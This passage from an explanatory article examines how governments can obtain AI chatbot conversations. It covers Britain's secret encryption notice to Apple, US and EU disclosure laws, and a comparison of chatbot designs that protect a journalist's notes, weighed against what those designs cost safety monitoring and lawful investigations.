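If a model runs entirely on the user's phone or laptop, the company never receives the prompt and has nothing to disclose. Anyone with a suitable computer can run downloadable models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's this way.

Users give up some capability when they run a model on their own device. Apple built Private Cloud Compute because the models that fit on a phone couldn't handle more complex requests. Conversations with a local model may also still leave the device. If the app includes its chats in an ordinary iCloud backup, Apple or its Chinese partner may be able to read them there. A local model that searches the web also sends its queries to an outside service.

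The police can still seize the device, but they would need to suspect its owner first, and they couldn't quietly search thousands of people's conversations through one company.

### Britain's order to Apple

A government that can't get readable data can order the company to change its product. Britain did this to Apple in January 2025 with a technical capability notice, issued under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Liberty (2026), a British civil rights group, describes these notices as secret orders that make companies alter their services so that the government can use its surveillance powers. A notice requires the company to remain able to supply data that officials request later, but does not itself demand any particular person's data.

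The dispute centred on Advanced Data Protection, the iCloud setting that leaves the encryption keys with the customer, but Computer Weekly reported that a court document described a broader notice covering all data stored on iCloud. The document was based on assumed facts, which let the case proceed without the government confirming anything. The notice also applied to customers worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

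In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. Apple said they could no longer get end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes. Fifteen other kinds, including passwords and health records, stayed end-to-end encrypted, as did iMessage. Apple couldn't turn the setting off for existing users, so it said they would eventually have to turn it off themselves or stop using iCloud.

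Apple could therefore still say that it had never built a back door, but new customers in Britain had lost the protection. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thought Apple had in effect complied by withdrawing the setting.

Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about British surveillance. American officials also objected, and Donald Trump compared the demand to what one hears about China. Britain reportedly withdrew the notice and issued another believed to apply only to British users, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case in October 2025, and by August 2026 Apple had brought a second.

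Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that companies that receive these notices can't talk about them. The government also refused to confirm that this one existed. On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* that the government had given Apple a notice. It held that the government had not shown that confirming this would damage national security. The contents remain secret, and the tribunal won't consider whether the notice is lawful until the first half of 2027. New British users still can't turn on the setting. As of 19 November, Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

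The government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that "the online world is no different". It says the notice only requires Apple to keep helping the police as it has for years. The government is right that the encryption setting puts some evidence beyond the reach of a valid warrant. But the police can search one house without changing the locks on any others, whereas Apple can be able to read any suspect's backup only if it keeps the keys to every customer's backup.

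At next year's hearing, the tribunal will consider whether the Act lets the government control which security features a company offers. If it does, the government could use a similar notice to make an AI company start storing conversations or withdraw a confidential mode. China could try the same under Article 30 of its Cybersecurity Law, which requires "technical support and assistance". Apple could at least challenge Britain's notice before independent judges, but the public waited almost two years for official confirmation that the notice existed.

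### Laws that forbid disclosure

Some laws prohibit companies from giving data to foreign governments. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally prohibits them from disclosing the content of communications to a foreign government unless that country has an agreement under the CLOUD Act, which China does not. But no binding ruling has applied the act to chatbot conversations, so a company that cited it to refuse a foreign order would be relying on an untested argument.

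The Act protects non-content data much less than content. It limits when a company can give such records to American government agencies, but not to foreign ones. An American company may therefore choose to give a foreign police force a user's name, login times and IP addresses.

Article 48 of the European Union's data protection regulation covers both kinds of data. It allows European authorities to recognise or enforce a foreign court's or agency's order for personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement. A company that transfers data unlawfully risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. But a company may still transfer data abroad on the regulation's other grounds, such as protecting someone's life. Article 48 also protects only data that the regulation covers. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area through its Irish company, so Article 48 would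 probably not protect a journalist in Asia whose account is with the American company.

Under both systems, the normal route for a foreign government is mutual legal assistance. If China wants someone's emails from an American company, it can ask the US Department of Justice, which needs a warrant from an American judge to obtain them. An agreement between the two countries that took effect in 2001 lets either refuse a request in a political case, so a request about Shi would almost certainly have failed. The procedure is also slow, even for ordinary crimes. A group of experts appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

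These laws bind the parent company and give its managers a good reason to refuse, but they don't bind the police in the host state. An officer in Beijing can still order an employee there to give access to an account, and American law won't protect that employee from a Chinese prosecutor. Zoom was an American company with servers in the United States, but its employee Xinjiang Jin allegedly gave Chinese officers user data.

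Employees are safer if the company has made it impossible for them to open users' accounts, but they may still be arrested. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not provided messages that a court wanted for a drug investigation. WhatsApp said it didn't have them. Another judge ordered Dzodan's release the next day, but in a country without independent courts he might have stayed in jail.

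### One journalist, five designs

Suppose a journalist in an authoritarian state pastes her notes on a secret directive into a chatbot on Tuesday night and asks for an article that a foreign website could publish. On Thursday, state security officers order the company to hand over her last two months of conversations and to record everything she writes from now on. In the table, the company has staff in that state and obeys any order it can carry out, except in cases where it has no presence there.

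| Design | Past conversations | Future conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot, with logs that local staff can open | Her notes, the draft article, two months of other chats, her name and IP addresses | Everything she writes |
| Ordinary chatbot, with logs abroad and no local staff or subsidiary | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it or another government helps | Nothing, with the same exceptions |
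| Chatbot that deletes each chat after replying, or encrypts it with a key only she holds | Account details, but no readable conversations | Everything she writes, once the company starts copying prompts |
| Confidential computing with no stored copy | Possibly account details; any web searches, without her name | Nothing, unless the company changes its software or the state breaks the hardware's protection |
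| Model on her own laptop | Nothing | Nothing, unless an update makes the app send out her prompts |

Deleting or encrypting each chat protects a user's past conversations, but a government could still order the company to start saving new ones. The user would have no way of knowing about the change. With confidential computing, the company would have to alter software that outsiders can inspect, which would take longer and might warn the user.

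Storing logs abroad protects them from a government only while the company stays out of that country. If the company later opens an office there and lets the staff look up accounts, officials can demand anything it has kept. If it never stored readable text, opening the office doesn't expose what earlier users wrote.

If the officers had the published article but no suspect, they could order a company with readable logs to find whoever had entered a sentence from it. In the last three designs, the company would have no readable past conversations to search. If the officers already suspected her, they could seize her laptop and phone, where the conversation might still be open.

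She also has to send the article to the website. If she uses an email account like Shi's, the police can get the article from the email company, however well the chatbot protected her notes.

### What these protections cost

Safety monitoring suffers most when a company can't see its users' conversations. OpenAI exposed a Chinese campaign against dissidents by reading status reports that one of the people involved had pasted into ChatGPT. It also reported the man in Florida who was planning to harm a former girlfriend. It could have done neither without access to the conversations.

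Confidential systems can still block harmful requests automatically. In Google's system, safety software checks the model's replies inside the protected hardware. Meta runs similar checks but designed its system so that staff can't learn the results, even by measuring traffic to the checking software. The model may refuse to help someone plan an attack, but nobody at Meta will know that the person asked, and nobody can connect the request with others like it.

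Personalisation becomes harder too, because a chatbot that remembers a user's job, health and family needs somewhere to store those details. The phone can store them and send them with each prompt, as Meta's system does with the current conversation, or the company can store them under a key that only the user holds. But a user who loses that key may lose everything it protects. Abdalla reports that members of the Global Network Initiative and outside experts discussed these trade-offs in 2026 and noted that the protection depends on how a company builds the system. PPC Land points out a commercial cost as well, because Meta can't use Incognito Chat to target advertising if it really can't read the conversations.

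Some lawful investigations would fail if AI companies kept no readable conversations. American agents identified a suspect in a child abuse case from his ChatGPT prompts, which such a company could not have given them. They had other evidence, including his chats with an undercover agent. Police can often find conversations on a suspect's phone, but these agents didn't yet know whose phone to look for.

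If a company's staff can retrieve a conversation for an American judge, they can also retrieve it for any other government with enough power over them or their employer. Meta compromises by offering a private mode alongside its ordinary chatbot, so most conversations can still be monitored. But a journalist has to realise that she needs the private mode before she pastes in her notes.
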